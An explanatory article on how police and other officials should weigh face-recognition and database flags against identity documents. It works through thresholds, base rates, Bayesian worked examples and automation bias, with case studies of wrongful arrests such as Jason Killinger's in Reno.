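# When a system's flag contradicts the documents: how frontline officials decide

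## What does it mean for a system's flag to contradict a document?

Police officers, border guards, benefits clerks and insurance reviewers often decide a case using both a computer system's output and papers about the person concerned. The two usually agree, but sometimes they conflict. According to *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), the lawsuit over Jason Killinger's arrest, a casino's face recognition software in Reno, Nevada, matched him in 2023 to a man it had banned, although Killinger produced a valid driving licence in a different name from the banned man's. Similarly, a wage database may list a job that does not appear on a benefit claimant's payslips, or a program may predict that a patient can leave a nursing home on a date when the medical notes show that the patient still cannot stand. The official has to act, sometimes within minutes, and either piece of evidence may be wrong.

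A *flag* is a system's signal that a person or a claim needs action. The *document in hand* is evidence, such as a licence, payslip or medical record, that the official can inspect when deciding.

### Four kinds of flag

A *one-to-one check* compares a person with a single record to confirm a claimed identity, as when an airport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. The flag is a failed match. It may mean that the traveller is an impostor, but Aware's developer documentation, *Comparison Scores*, explains that someone who has aged or grown a beard can also score very low against their own picture. The check can also pass an impostor who looks enough like the photograph, in which case no flag appears. Under good conditions both errors are rare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reported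 that the best system in March 2026, when set to accept one in a million mismatched pairs of police mugshots, rejected about one in 500 true pairs.

A *one-to-many search* compares a person with every record on a list to find who they might be, even if they haven't claimed an identity. The list may hold mugshots, driving licence photographs or, as in Reno, photographs of people barred from a casino. The search is often a one-to-one comparison repeated for each image, so a longer list makes it more likely that someone on it will resemble the person at the camera. That resemblance can cause a *false alert*, a flag on someone to whom it does not apply. If a clerk has filed a photograph under the wrong name, the software can also match the face correctly and still produce the wrong identity.

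A *database lookup* searches for a name, a number or a date of birth, rather than comparing likenesses, and returns whatever the record holds. INTERPOL's *Identity and travel document fraud* describes one such database, the international police organisation's record of lost, stolen and revoked travel documents. The computing is simple, and the failures are in the record-keeping. A record may be out of date because the owner reported a passport lost and found it a week later. It may be missing because an employer filed late. Or it may belong to somebody else, because two people share a name and a birth date and the system has linked one person's wages or convictions to the other.

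Strictly speaking, a *predictive score* describes people who resemble the person being assessed. A program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to calculate, for example, how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or how many days of care a patient will need. The score can be wrong because the past cases were unlike the current one or because their records contained errors. The program can also predict something close to, but different from, what the official wants to know, such as whom investigators picked out in the past rather than who committed fraud.

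A flag can contradict a document in different ways. A passport number is either on the list of stolen passports or not, and the dispute is about whether the entry should still be there. A prediction that most patients with this diagnosis go home after two weeks is compatible with a note that this patient cannot climb stairs, and the two conflict only when someone turns the prediction into a decision. A face match against a licence in another name can have several explanations. The software may have picked out a lookalike, the licence may be fake or belong to someone else, or one person may hold genuine papers in two names.

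### How a face search works

POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, divides the process into three steps. First, the software finds the face in an image someone supplies. It then turns the features of the face into a *template*, a string of numbers. Finally, it compares that template with the templates on the list and gives each pair a *similarity score*, a number for how alike the two are. Developers build this ability by training a neural network on a huge number of photographs, adjusting its parameters, typically tens of millions of them, so that two pictures of one person score higher than pictures of two different people.

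Whoever runs the system then chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the system reports a match. British police use a scale from zero, the lowest similarity, to one, the highest, according to Computer Weekly's coverage of official tests. Some live police systems have a threshold of 0.6 and ignore lower scores. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes what happens next with street cameras. When a passer-by scores above the threshold against someone on the *watchlist*, the list of people the police are looking for, the system sends both images to an officer. The officer compares them and decides whether to approach the passer-by.

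A lower threshold produces more alerts and more false ones, while a higher one misses more wanted people. No setting removes both errors, so what counts as a match is partly a policy choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after tests in 2024 showed that searches of the national police database produced more wrong matches for women and Black people. The faces in the database stayed the same, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

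Amazon had a similar argument over its Rekognition software, which came with a default threshold of 80%. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested it at that setting, it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

Some searches have no effective threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with any higher threshold "identification". In an investigation, the software returns a ranked list of candidates, however poor the likeness, and a person picks from it. Clare Garvie, a technical expert for defence lawyers, described such lists in a 2019 affidavit published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. She wrote that the New York police system produced 200 or more candidates per search,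 and she cited documents from one police department showing that a person whom police investigated and ultimately charged had ranked 319th. Before the software calculates any score, someone also chooses the photograph to search with and the database to search, and sometimes edits the photograph.

A "100% match" is at most the top score on a scale of likeness, and it doesn't make it certain that two photographs show the same person. Photographs of identical twins, for example, might score close to the maximum. Garvie points out that a score of 99% does not mean there is a 99% chance that the photographs show the same person. Other products give the same kind of result as a figure like 535.000 out of an unknown total, or as a star rating, which is clearly not a probability. ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018), a developer's glossary, warns against reading any meaning into a score without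 knowing the distribution of scores behind it, which differs between vendors.

To turn a similarity score into the probability that the flag is correct, an official would need two figures that the score doesn't include: how often two different people score that high, and the *base rate*, the share of people checked to whom the flag would truly apply. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* states that face recognition is probabilistic, so no algorithm can match anyone with 100 percent certainty.

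An officer who then compares the two pictures by eye adds less than one might hope. NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the search often put the right person first, but with a score so weak that it could not separate true matches from false ones, and a human had to judge. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the pairs software cannot resolve tend to be hard for people too. *Independent corroboration* is evidence whose errors come from a different source than the flag's errors. A second look at the same two faces therefore does not qualify, though a fingerprint comes much closer.

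### What a document proves and how it fails

A driving licence, like a similarity score, rests on several claims. Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, a set of guidelines for establishing who someone is, the document must be authentic, accurate and still valid, and the person presenting it must be its rightful owner. The licence's reliability also depends on the issuer, who may have checked the original applicant carefully or hardly at all.

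The most obvious problem with a document is that it may be fake. The National Document Fraud Unit's *Guidance on examining identity documents (accessible)*, from the British Home Office, distinguishes a counterfeit, which is a complete imitation, from a forgery, which is a genuine document that someone has altered, for instance by replacing the photograph. Officials can detect many of both with simple equipment. Under ultraviolet light, for example, security paper looks dull, while ordinary commercial paper glows. A payslip or a doctor's letter usually has no security features, so an official who doubts one has to ring the employer or the clinic.

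Ultraviolet light doesn't help detect an impostor, who carries somebody else's genuine document. The unit suggests asking the holder to reproduce the signature without seeing it, and comparing the holder's face with the photograph feature by feature, including the ears. But the same resemblance that lets an impostor pass can also produce a false alert, so an official who notices only that two faces look alike has learned little about which has happened.

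A genuine document that someone obtained by fraud is an even harder case. According to INTERPOL, people usually get one by using false supporting papers, a corrupt official, or impersonation of the rightful holder. The photograph then matches the person, the card is real, and the issuing office confirms that the licence is valid. Arizona's transport department, ADOT, described a woman who allegedly held a driving licence under another woman's date of birth and Social Security number while her own licence was suspended. The department looks for such fraud by comparing a photograph with the others in its licence database, and a face match can correctly reveal a false identity even when the licence appears flawless.

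An outdated document can make someone's status look worse or better than it is. All of Britain's biometric residence permits, the cards that used to prove immigration status, have expired, and an online record has replaced them. Someone with an expired card may still have the right to stay, and in that case the database is the better evidence. A card can also look valid after an authority has withdrawn the permission it shows. An honest person's papers can differ from the records because of a recent marriage or move. NIST allows for such mismatches, and also accepts that an expired document can still be useful proof of identity.

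### What the official can do

When a system's flag contradicts a document, an official can follow either one, look for a third source of evidence, or refer the case to someone else.

An official can wrongly follow a flag and arrest the wrong man, stop a benefit that was due or end care that a patient needs. The official can also wrongly override one and let a wanted man leave, admit an impostor or pay a fraudulent claim. Complaints and lawsuits document the first error far better than the second, because people harmed by the first are usually present and object, while those harmed by the second are mostly elsewhere and may never hear of it.

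A third source helps to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the other two. Asking the licensing office about a licence largely settles whether it is forged but does not rule out fraud or impersonation, whereas fingerprints can expose an impostor whose papers are perfect. An official can also refer the case to someone with more time or training. NIST's guidelines provide for a "trusted referee" with extra training in handling applicants whose papers are missing or whose details do not match. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. The article allows national or EU law to waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and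 asylum, where officials are most likely to encounter these matches.

Both options have drawbacks. While the official makes calls, the person waits, perhaps in handcuffs or without money, and somebody still has to decide afterwards which evidence to believe.

### Override, deference and automation bias

An *override* is a decision by the official that goes against the flag. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person in charge can "disregard, override or reverse" the output. *Deference* is following the flag despite other evidence against it that is available to the official.

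Under the second half of that definition, a border guard who stops a traveller because the passport number is on the stolen list, and who has no reason to doubt the entry, has followed a flag without deferring to it. The same is true of a clerk who sees that a payslip conflicts with the wage record, rings the employer and learns that the payslip is false. Deference also doesn't depend on the outcome. An officer who refuses to look at a valid licence has deferred even if the person presenting it turns out to be an impostor. Judging whether an official deferred therefore requires knowing what evidence was within reach as well as what the official decided.

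Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, make a similar distinction. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the field's terms, calling over-reliance on an aid "misuse" and under-use, which false alarms often cause, "disuse". It calls reliance "appropriate" when trust matches the aid's actual reliability.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a system's output more weight than its reliability warrants. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that people who show this bias discount information that contradicts the system, such as the valid licence an official has in hand. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe the bias as excessive and unjustified trust. The Act refers to "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, a definition they call legally expedient but scientifically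 simplified. Read literally, it would include a guard who habitually relies on a reliable system.

Researchers first studied the tendency in people monitoring automated equipment in cockpits and control rooms. They found errors of omission, in which people missed a problem because the system had not signalled it, and errors of commission, in which people acted on the system's wrong advice. An official who wrongly follows a flag over a document makes an error of commission. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the pattern to limited attention. According to the account of their analysis in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are most likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about.

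Deference is something an official does in a particular case, and automation bias is only one possible reason for it. A clerk may defer because a supervisor insists, or because overriding the flag requires a written justification and agreeing with it does not. A single arrest or stopped payment rarely shows why the official deferred. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to find automation bias hard to prove, partly for much the same reason and partly because in many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been.

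## How much should a flag count against a document?

An official choosing between a flag and a document needs to know roughly how likely the flag was to be right before the person showed the document. The error rates that police forces publish for their cameras aren't enough to work this out, because the likelihood also depends on how many of the people walking past are on the list. For example, two camera operations in London had almost the same error rate but opposite results.

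### One error rate, two outcomes

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces and received 2,077 alerts. Ten were false, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes.

The British Transport Police, the force for the railways, started a pilot of live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and took its figures from the newspaper Metro, but a spokesperson for the force confirmed six months into the pilot that no alert had led to a confirmed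 match, as Jaffer reports in *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout*.

The Metropolitan Police had 3.2 false alerts per million faces, close to the British Transport Police's 3.0. But about 99.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct, and none of the British Transport Police's were.

Statisticians call the *share of flags that are correct* the positive predictive value. An official responding to a flag needs this figure because they are dealing with someone the system has picked out, not a random passer-by.

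"Correct" in these counts means only that the person was on the watchlist, which also includes people the police just want to check on, such as sex offenders under court conditions. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from that year's deployments, fewer than half the number of alerts.

Readers can easily confuse the rate of false alerts per alert with the rate per face scanned, and official documents don't always make clear which they mean. The British Transport Police, in its answers to frequently asked questions, put the Metropolitan Police's record at about "1 in 230,000 recognitions being incorrect". A reader could reasonably take a recognition to be an alert, but the Metropolitan Police had only 2,077 alerts in the year, and about one in 208 was false, so the figure makes sense only per face scanned.

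Police in Western Australia reported an error rate of 0.00065% for a five-month trial, or nine false alerts among 1,380,882 faces scanned. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) notes that a civil liberties group disputes the calculation. The police also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten people located for welfare checks. If these were all separate people and the only correct alerts, about 3% of alerts were false, which is still a good result but several thousand times the reported rate.

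### Why the base rate matters so much

If nobody on a watchlist walks past the camera, every alert is false, however good the software is. As more listed people appear in the crowd, the number of correct alerts rises while the number of false ones hardly changes, so a larger share of alerts is correct even though the system has not improved.

The two London forces differ in a similar way. Both set the threshold at 0.64, so a stricter setting at the stations cannot explain the gap between them, but their lists were different. The British Transport Police listed only people it was interested in, using its own custody photographs. The Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records lists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people.

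In the year of Metropolitan Police figures, about one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert. At that rate, the railway pilot's first 330,000 faces would have produced about 220 correct alerts. A closer comparison is the Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which used fixed cameras instead of a van. It scanned over 470,000 faces and also had a single false alert, but it led to more than 170 arrests, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

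Jaffer reports that during the deployments at the railway stations, officers arrested four people wanted by other forces, but none of those arrests came from a face match. A list limited to one force's own suspects would not normally include those four people. The relevant base rate is therefore the share of passers-by who are on this particular list, and a force can change that share overnight by changing the list.

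### How little one alert can prove

The railway pilot's rate of three false alerts per million rests on a single event. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the force had scanned over 500,000 faces and still had only one false match. The extra scans alone had brought the rate below two per million. On the June figures, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 17 per million.

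The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts narrow the range to between about 1.5 and 6 per million faces. The force's log for January to mid-October 2026 supports this range. Its entries sum to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or 3.7 false alerts per million faces, with 99.4% of alerts correct. The force marked about 50 of the alerts as true but unconfirmed and left about a dozen more uncategorised. If all of these were false, about 97% of alerts would still be correct.

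The June figures also don't show that flags at railway stations are always wrong. If half of all station alerts were correct in the long run, the first would still be false half the time. The absence of correct alerts among 330,000 faces is better evidence than one false flag, but the true rate could still be as high as about nine correct alerts per million faces. With three false alerts per million, 75% of flags would then be correct. The June figures are therefore compatible with anywhere from none to about three-quarters of flags being correct. The range may be wider, because commuters pass the same camera repeatedly and the 330,000 faces therefore belong to fewer people.

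A clean record over a small number of faces proves even less. A Home Office trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. A system making three errors per million would average 0.02 false alerts in a trial of that size, and one a hundred times worse would average about two. The trial does suggest that the system beat its much weaker target of one false alert per thousand faces.

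Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether errors fall evenly across groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were for Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That statement is hard to assess without knowing what share of the people scanned were Black. If the system treated everyone alike and a third of those scanned were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for Black people about once in 300 tries. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18. If false alerts are more common in one group, a flag on a member of that group deserves less weight than the overall figure suggests.

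### Combining a flag with a licence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, because the thing is true three times for every time it is false. For a watchlist, the rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (how often listed people produce the evidence ÷ how often other people produce it)*

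The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence equally common in both groups has a ratio of one and changes nothing.

In this invented example, one passer-by in 100,000 is on the list. The system flags 90% of listed people who walk past (its hit rate) and three in a million of everyone else. Before any flag, the odds that a given passer-by is listed are 1 to 99,999. The flag's likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.000003, or 300,000. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 3 to 1, so the flag is right about 75% of the time.

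Counting people gives the same answer. Among ten million passers-by, 100 are on the list and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags about 30 of the others, so 90 of the roughly 120 flags are correct.

If a system correctly flags nine people in a million and wrongly flags three, one flag in four is wrong. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to confuse the three-in-a-million rate with the one-in-four rate. The example is not especially unfavorable to the technology, since nine correct flags per million is about the highest rate consistent with the railway pilot's June figures.

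Now the flagged person produces a driving licence in a name other than the listed one, and the issuing office confirms it. Suppose that 95% of innocent people can do this, and the rest have left their licence at home or never had one. Suppose also that one listed person in 200 can do it, using a genuine licence that they borrowed, stole or obtained by fraud. The likelihood ratio is 0.005/0.95, or 1/190. The odds that the person is listed fall from 3:1 to about 1:63, and the probability falls from 75% to about 1.6%.

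Most of that drop depends on how rare impostor documents are. If one listed person in five carries a convincing licence in another name, the ratio is only about 1 to 5 and the probability is about 39%. The starting probability matters just as much. If it is the Metropolitan Police's 99.5% (2,067 correct alerts to ten false ones), a confirmed licence lowers it only to about 52%, even at the original rate of impostor documents.

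| Chance that the flag is right before the licence | After a confirmed licence, if 1 listed person in 200 carries one | After a confirmed licence, if 1 listed person in 5 carries one |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (constructed example) | 1.6% | 39% |
| 99.5% (Metropolitan Police, 2024–25) | 52% | 98% |

An official can know some of these quantities much better than others. A force can count its alerts and its false alerts. To measure the hit rate, it has to send volunteers past the cameras, because its daily records don't include the listed people whom the cameras miss. The impostor rate is the hardest to know, and the Metropolitan Police's log has no column for it. That rate presumably varies with the offence, since a man wanted for identity fraud is more likely to hold good papers in another name than a man wanted for a pub fight. An officer can therefore use the table to see which unknowns could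 change the decision, but not to establish that the answer is 1.6% rather than 3%.

The rule also works for flags that don't involve faces. In another constructed case, a program predicts an 80% chance that a patient will be ready to go home after two weeks. On the fourteenth day, a nurse writes that the patient cannot stand. If 2% of patients who are ready and 60% of those who are not ready cannot stand, the chance that this patient is ready drops to about 12%.

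### When a second look is the same evidence again

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one is calculated given the evidence already used. Otherwise, an official can count a single fact twice and become almost certain on the basis of that fact alone.

Comparing photographs is the most common example. A face search picks out people who look alike, including relatives. London's cameras, for instance, flagged Shaun Thompson as his brother. An officer who sees a strong resemblance between the two pictures is therefore seeing the same resemblance the software measured.

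An officer's agreement with a flag is weaker evidence than the officer's accuracy on random pairs would suggest, because the software selects people who look alike. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that officers recognise 95% of true pairs and wrongly accept half of the lookalikes the software selects. An officer's "yes" then has a ratio of 1.9 and raises the probability that the flag is right from 75% to 85%. If officers wrongly accepted only one in 100, as they might with strangers paired at random, the ratio would be 95 and the probability would rise to over 99%. A second officer who studies the same pictures adds even less, because the pairs the first officer got wrong are the hardest ones, and people make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces anyway.

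The British Transport Police require "two levels of human adjudication" before anyone approaches a flagged person. According to the force's public description of the pilot, an officer compares the camera image with the person they see. This can confirm that the officer has found the right passer-by, but the officer needs the watchlist photograph to establish that the passer-by is the person on the watchlist. Human review may still stop some errors. Metropolitan Police officers left four of the ten falsely flagged people alone, though the force did not say whether the officers had noticed a difference or just lost sight of them.

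Facts that the software did not use can add much more. Height, for example, is useful mainly for ruling people out. If the custody record gives 1.90 metres and the person is 1.70, the resemblance no longer matters much. A matching height adds only a little, since many people share it.

A matching date of birth is much rarer. Even among adults born within the same ten years, only about one in 3,650 was born on a given day. If the licence has a different name but the listed person's exact date of birth, the official should seriously consider that one person may have two identities. A different date helps the holder only to the extent that the licence is known to be theirs, because an impostor using someone else's licence would also be showing that person's date of birth.

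Fingerprints are better still if the police hold the listed person's prints, because they differ between brothers, even identical twins. A surname or home address is poor evidence against someone who may be the listed person's brother.

The same caution applies to evidence in the holder's favour. A thief with a stolen wallet may have a licence, a bank card and a library card in the same name, so the three cards are not three independent confirmations of identity. A bank's confirmation of a customer's name adds nothing if the bank relied on a fraudulently obtained licence to open the account. A document may also have been used to produce the flag. If the program that predicted the patient's discharge date used the nurse's note, a reviewer who gives the prediction less weight because of the note counts it twice.

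### When the document should lose

A document makes a flag more likely wrong than right only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the flag's prior odds of being right. The confirmed licence in the example has a ratio of 190 to 1, which is enough for any flag that is right less than about 99.5% of the time. The Metropolitan Police's flags in 2024–25 were right almost exactly that often. With the force's 2026 figures, the 52% becomes about 47%. The evidence is therefore about evenly balanced, and an official who treated either the alert or the licence as decisive would be wrong about half the time.

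The flag should outweigh the document more clearly where impostor papers are common among the people on the list, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A fingerprint match should also outweigh the document, as should a flag when the document fails its own checks. An unconfirmed licence is weaker evidence than a confirmed one because it could also be forged. A licence that the issuing office has no record of supports the flag, since few innocent people carry a fake.

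A genuine document sometimes has no weight as evidence. People whose residence permits have been withdrawn can show the same card as people with valid permits, so the card's likelihood ratio is about one. Similarly, a passport on the stolen list is genuine whether it is presented by a thief or by an owner who has found it again. The facts that distinguish these two cases are whether the holder is the person it was issued to and whether the owner reported finding it.

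Officials can't decide what to do from these probabilities alone, because acting on a false flag and dismissing a correct one cause different harms, and checking further is itself a burden. A fingerprint check is most useful near 50%, where its result is likely to change the decision. At 1.6%, a check that takes a minute might still be worthwhile if the listed person is dangerous, but it would be hard to justify keeping someone in handcuffs while the officer waits for a scanner.

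## What have police officers done when papers contradicted a match?

Richard Jager, a police officer in Reno, chose a face match over a valid driving licence when he arrested Jason Killinger. The arrest is unusually well recorded because Jager wore a camera. Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper, quotes the recording at length in the complaint she filed in July 2025. Her account of what happened before Jager arrived, and of what he should have concluded, is one side of a lawsuit. Jager gave a rather different view of the arrest when he testified in January 2026.

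### The arrest at the Peppermill casino

By Killinger's account, he was a regular at the Peppermill casino and played craps that night with a player's card in his own name. As he left soon after 3 a.m. on 17 September 2023, a guard greeted him as "Mike" and asked for identification. Killinger showed his licence, and the guard apologised to "Mr. Killinger" and backed off, in effect overriding the flag. Moments later other guards handcuffed Killinger, took him to the security office and accused him of being M.E., a man the casino had barred that March for sleeping on the premises.

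The recorded conversation starts at 5:48 a.m. on the camera's clock. Elsewhere the complaint puts Jager's arrival at least about an hour earlier, so the clock is more reliable for intervals than for the time of day. Within a minute Jager had Killinger's licence in his hand. The guards told him that their software had matched the man to M.E., and he said, "You guys have this fancy software." He compared the licence with the casino's copy of M.E.'s licence and reasoned aloud that the man had shown a fake one either in March or now. Then he went outside and asked the police department to check both licences. Both came back valid, and neither man had ever been arrested.

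The records check ruled out the theory that one licence was fake, but Jager then adopted another theory that was consistent with the match. He told his supervisor by phone that he had a feeling Killinger had "a hookup with the DMV", the state's licensing office, and so held two registered licences with different names and birth dates. He acknowledged that Killinger might be telling the truth but doubted it, partly because "their software is pretty cool". The supervisor had already suggested arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints. According to Keyser-Cooper, the supervisor never asked what other identification Killinger had.

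The Arizona case shows that Jager's theory was possible. But he had little evidence for it beyond the resemblance and the match, and the records check could not distinguish two men who looked alike from one man who had help from a friend at the licensing office.

Jager could have tested the match by comparing Killinger with the description on M.E.'s licence. According to Keyser-Cooper, M.E. had hazel eyes, was five years older and 50 pounds lighter, and was a different height. Killinger had blue eyes and stood 6 feet 1 inch. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* (Conneller, 2026) describes M.E. as the shorter man. Checking Killinger's eyes and height would have taken less than a minute, and the result would not have depended on whether his own licence was genuine. No single difference is conclusive, since weight changes and a licence can contain mistakes, but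 together they were good evidence that Killinger and M.E. were different people.

Killinger pointed to the endorsements on his licence, which allowed him to drive double and triple trailers. Jager checked and agreed that M.E.'s licence had none. This was weaker evidence, because a man with two licences might have taken the truck-driving tests under only one name. Killinger then offered a payslip from his car. He had worked for the parcel company UPS for nearly 20 years, which an accomplice at the licensing office could not easily have invented. Jager replied that only fingerprints could settle it.

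The casino's own records were even closer at hand. Killinger estimates that he had gambled there hundreds of times, so his player's account could have shown whether the staff knew him as Killinger before they barred M.E. If they did, he would have gained little by giving a different name when the guards woke him.

Jager told Killinger he was going to jail 26 minutes after their first recorded exchange. He explained that trespassing usually led to a citation, but that he could not cite a man he could not identify. In his report, he relied on a department order about citations and wrote that Killinger had "conflicting identification". Keyser-Cooper calls this a fabrication, because Killinger gave one name throughout and M.E.'s licence came from the casino's files. Jager also said that Killinger would have received a citation if he had admitted to being M.E., so Killinger was worse off for giving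 his real name.

The recording also shows that Jager was unsure. He told Killinger that he might have a doppelgänger, but that the pictures were strikingly similar, a remark that Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* also quotes. He told another officer, "This poor guy might legitimately be somebody else." At the jail he admitted to half believing Killinger, then came back to the software's 100 percent match. He held back a second charge in case Killinger had given his real name. Despite these doubts, Jager deferred to the software and left it to the jail to find out whether the match was right.

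The fingerprint check identified the prisoner as Killinger. It could easily have found nothing, since neither man had an arrest record. By Keyser-Cooper's count, Killinger spent about eleven hours in custody and nearly four in handcuffs. A doctor found strained shoulders and bruised wrists the next day. City prosecutors still pursued him for trespassing, now under his own name, although the casino had never barred anyone called Killinger. The case was still open on his trial date that November and was eventually dismissed.

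On the night of the arrest, Jager told Killinger that "a reasonable and prudent person" would draw the same conclusion from the software and the pictures. But at his deposition (an interview under oath before trial) on 22 January 2026, he took full responsibility and testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none, according to the amended complaint quoted by Biometric Update. That summary comes from Killinger's side. This Is Reno Radio (2026), drawing on newly filed court documents, reports that Jager also apologised and acknowledged that he'd had no training in face recognition.

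Killinger has settled with the casino on undisclosed terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*, and is now suing the city as well as Jager. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the ACLU are supporting his lawsuit, according to Burt (2026) in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. The suit was still under way in mid-October 2026, when Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, identified officer training as the central question for the city.

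### Shaun Thompson's passport and bank cards

Shaun Thompson's encounter with the Metropolitan Police in February 2024 was shorter and ended without an arrest. Officers stopped him as he passed London Bridge station because a live camera had misidentified him as his brother, who was on their watchlist.

Big Brother Watch, which supported Thompson's later legal challenge, says the stop lasted almost 30 minutes. It says officers asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest although he had shown them several identity documents, including bank cards and his passport details. In an earlier BBC interview, Thompson said the stop lasted about 20 minutes and ended after he handed over a copy of his passport. The passport may have helped end the stop, but it did not resolve the officers' doubts as soon as he produced it.

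The bank cards were weak evidence of identity because they had no photograph and the brothers might share a surname. A passport is better evidence because it gives a first name and date of birth, which the officers could have compared with the wanted man's. Even if the details differed, the wanted man could have been carrying his brother's passport.

A fingerprint scan might have ruled Thompson out, but it requires an innocent person to give the police more personal data to correct their mistake. The officers could easily have asked Thompson whether he had a brother. A wanted man could lie, but the officers could have checked the brother's name and date of birth.

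### Two investigations in which a licence could not help

The flag on Killinger identified him as someone else, though he had his licence with him. Detectives in Florida and Kentucky instead used face searches to name an unknown person in an image. If such a search picks the wrong man, his licence only confirms that he is the person the software named, so he needs evidence that he was somewhere else.

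On 2 November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, responded to a report that a man in a McDonald's had tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. A face search using grainy surveillance footage listed Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, as a possible match. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, treated the match as a near-certain identification and left contrary evidence out of his arrest warrant application.

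The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, a five-hour journey according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. Dillon told police he had never been to the town. A search of a database of number-plate sightings also suggested that his vehicles had not been in the county around that date. Dillon also says he has distinctive features that the suspect lacked.

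The number-plate search was weak evidence by itself, because cameras cover only some roads and a suspect can travel in someone else's car. The report that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant was harder to reconcile with the match, because a man from Fort Myers could have visited once but could hardly have been a regular. That report might have been wrong, but the conflict was a reason to look into Dillon's movements before asking for a warrant. His phone, bank or work records might have placed him elsewhere.

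O'Connell looked for a second opinion, but he relied on a photo array shown to a witness who had not seen the crime. A photo array is a set of photographs from which a witness tries to pick the suspect. When an array is built around a face match, the software has picked a candidate who looks like the culprit, and the police then choose other photographs that look like the candidate. The candidate is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the array does, even if he is innocent. Dillon's lawyers count 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face searches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from such an array.

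The warrant application of 31 July 2024 came almost nine months after the incident, so O'Connell had far longer to check than Jager did. Police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife and held him overnight, and he pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. The department's written order described face search results as leads only, but Dillon alleges that it didn't tell officers how to corroborate a lead. His account has not yet been tested at trial.

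ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 in a case over a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented. Osorio alleges that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, relied solely on a face match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A federal judge allowed the suit to proceed in November 2026.

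### When the flag is on a car

Officers have made similar mistakes with number-plate cameras. Late one evening in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's number plate as a 7, and the resulting number belonged to a stolen vehicle. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a sergeant then pulled in behind her Lexus without checking the whole plate against the wanted number. Several officers pointed guns at Green and handcuffed her before anyone established that her car was not stolen.

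The officers in the camera car could not read the plate in their dark, blurry photograph. They asked a dispatcher to check the number, who confirmed that a vehicle with that plate was stolen. But the officers had given the dispatcher the camera's misreading, so the check confirmed that the database entry existed without establishing that it was about Green. The dispatcher's record also described a grey GMC truck, whereas Green was driving a burgundy saloon. Thieves sometimes move plates between vehicles, so the difference did not prove the flag wrong, but it was a strong reason to read the plate again.

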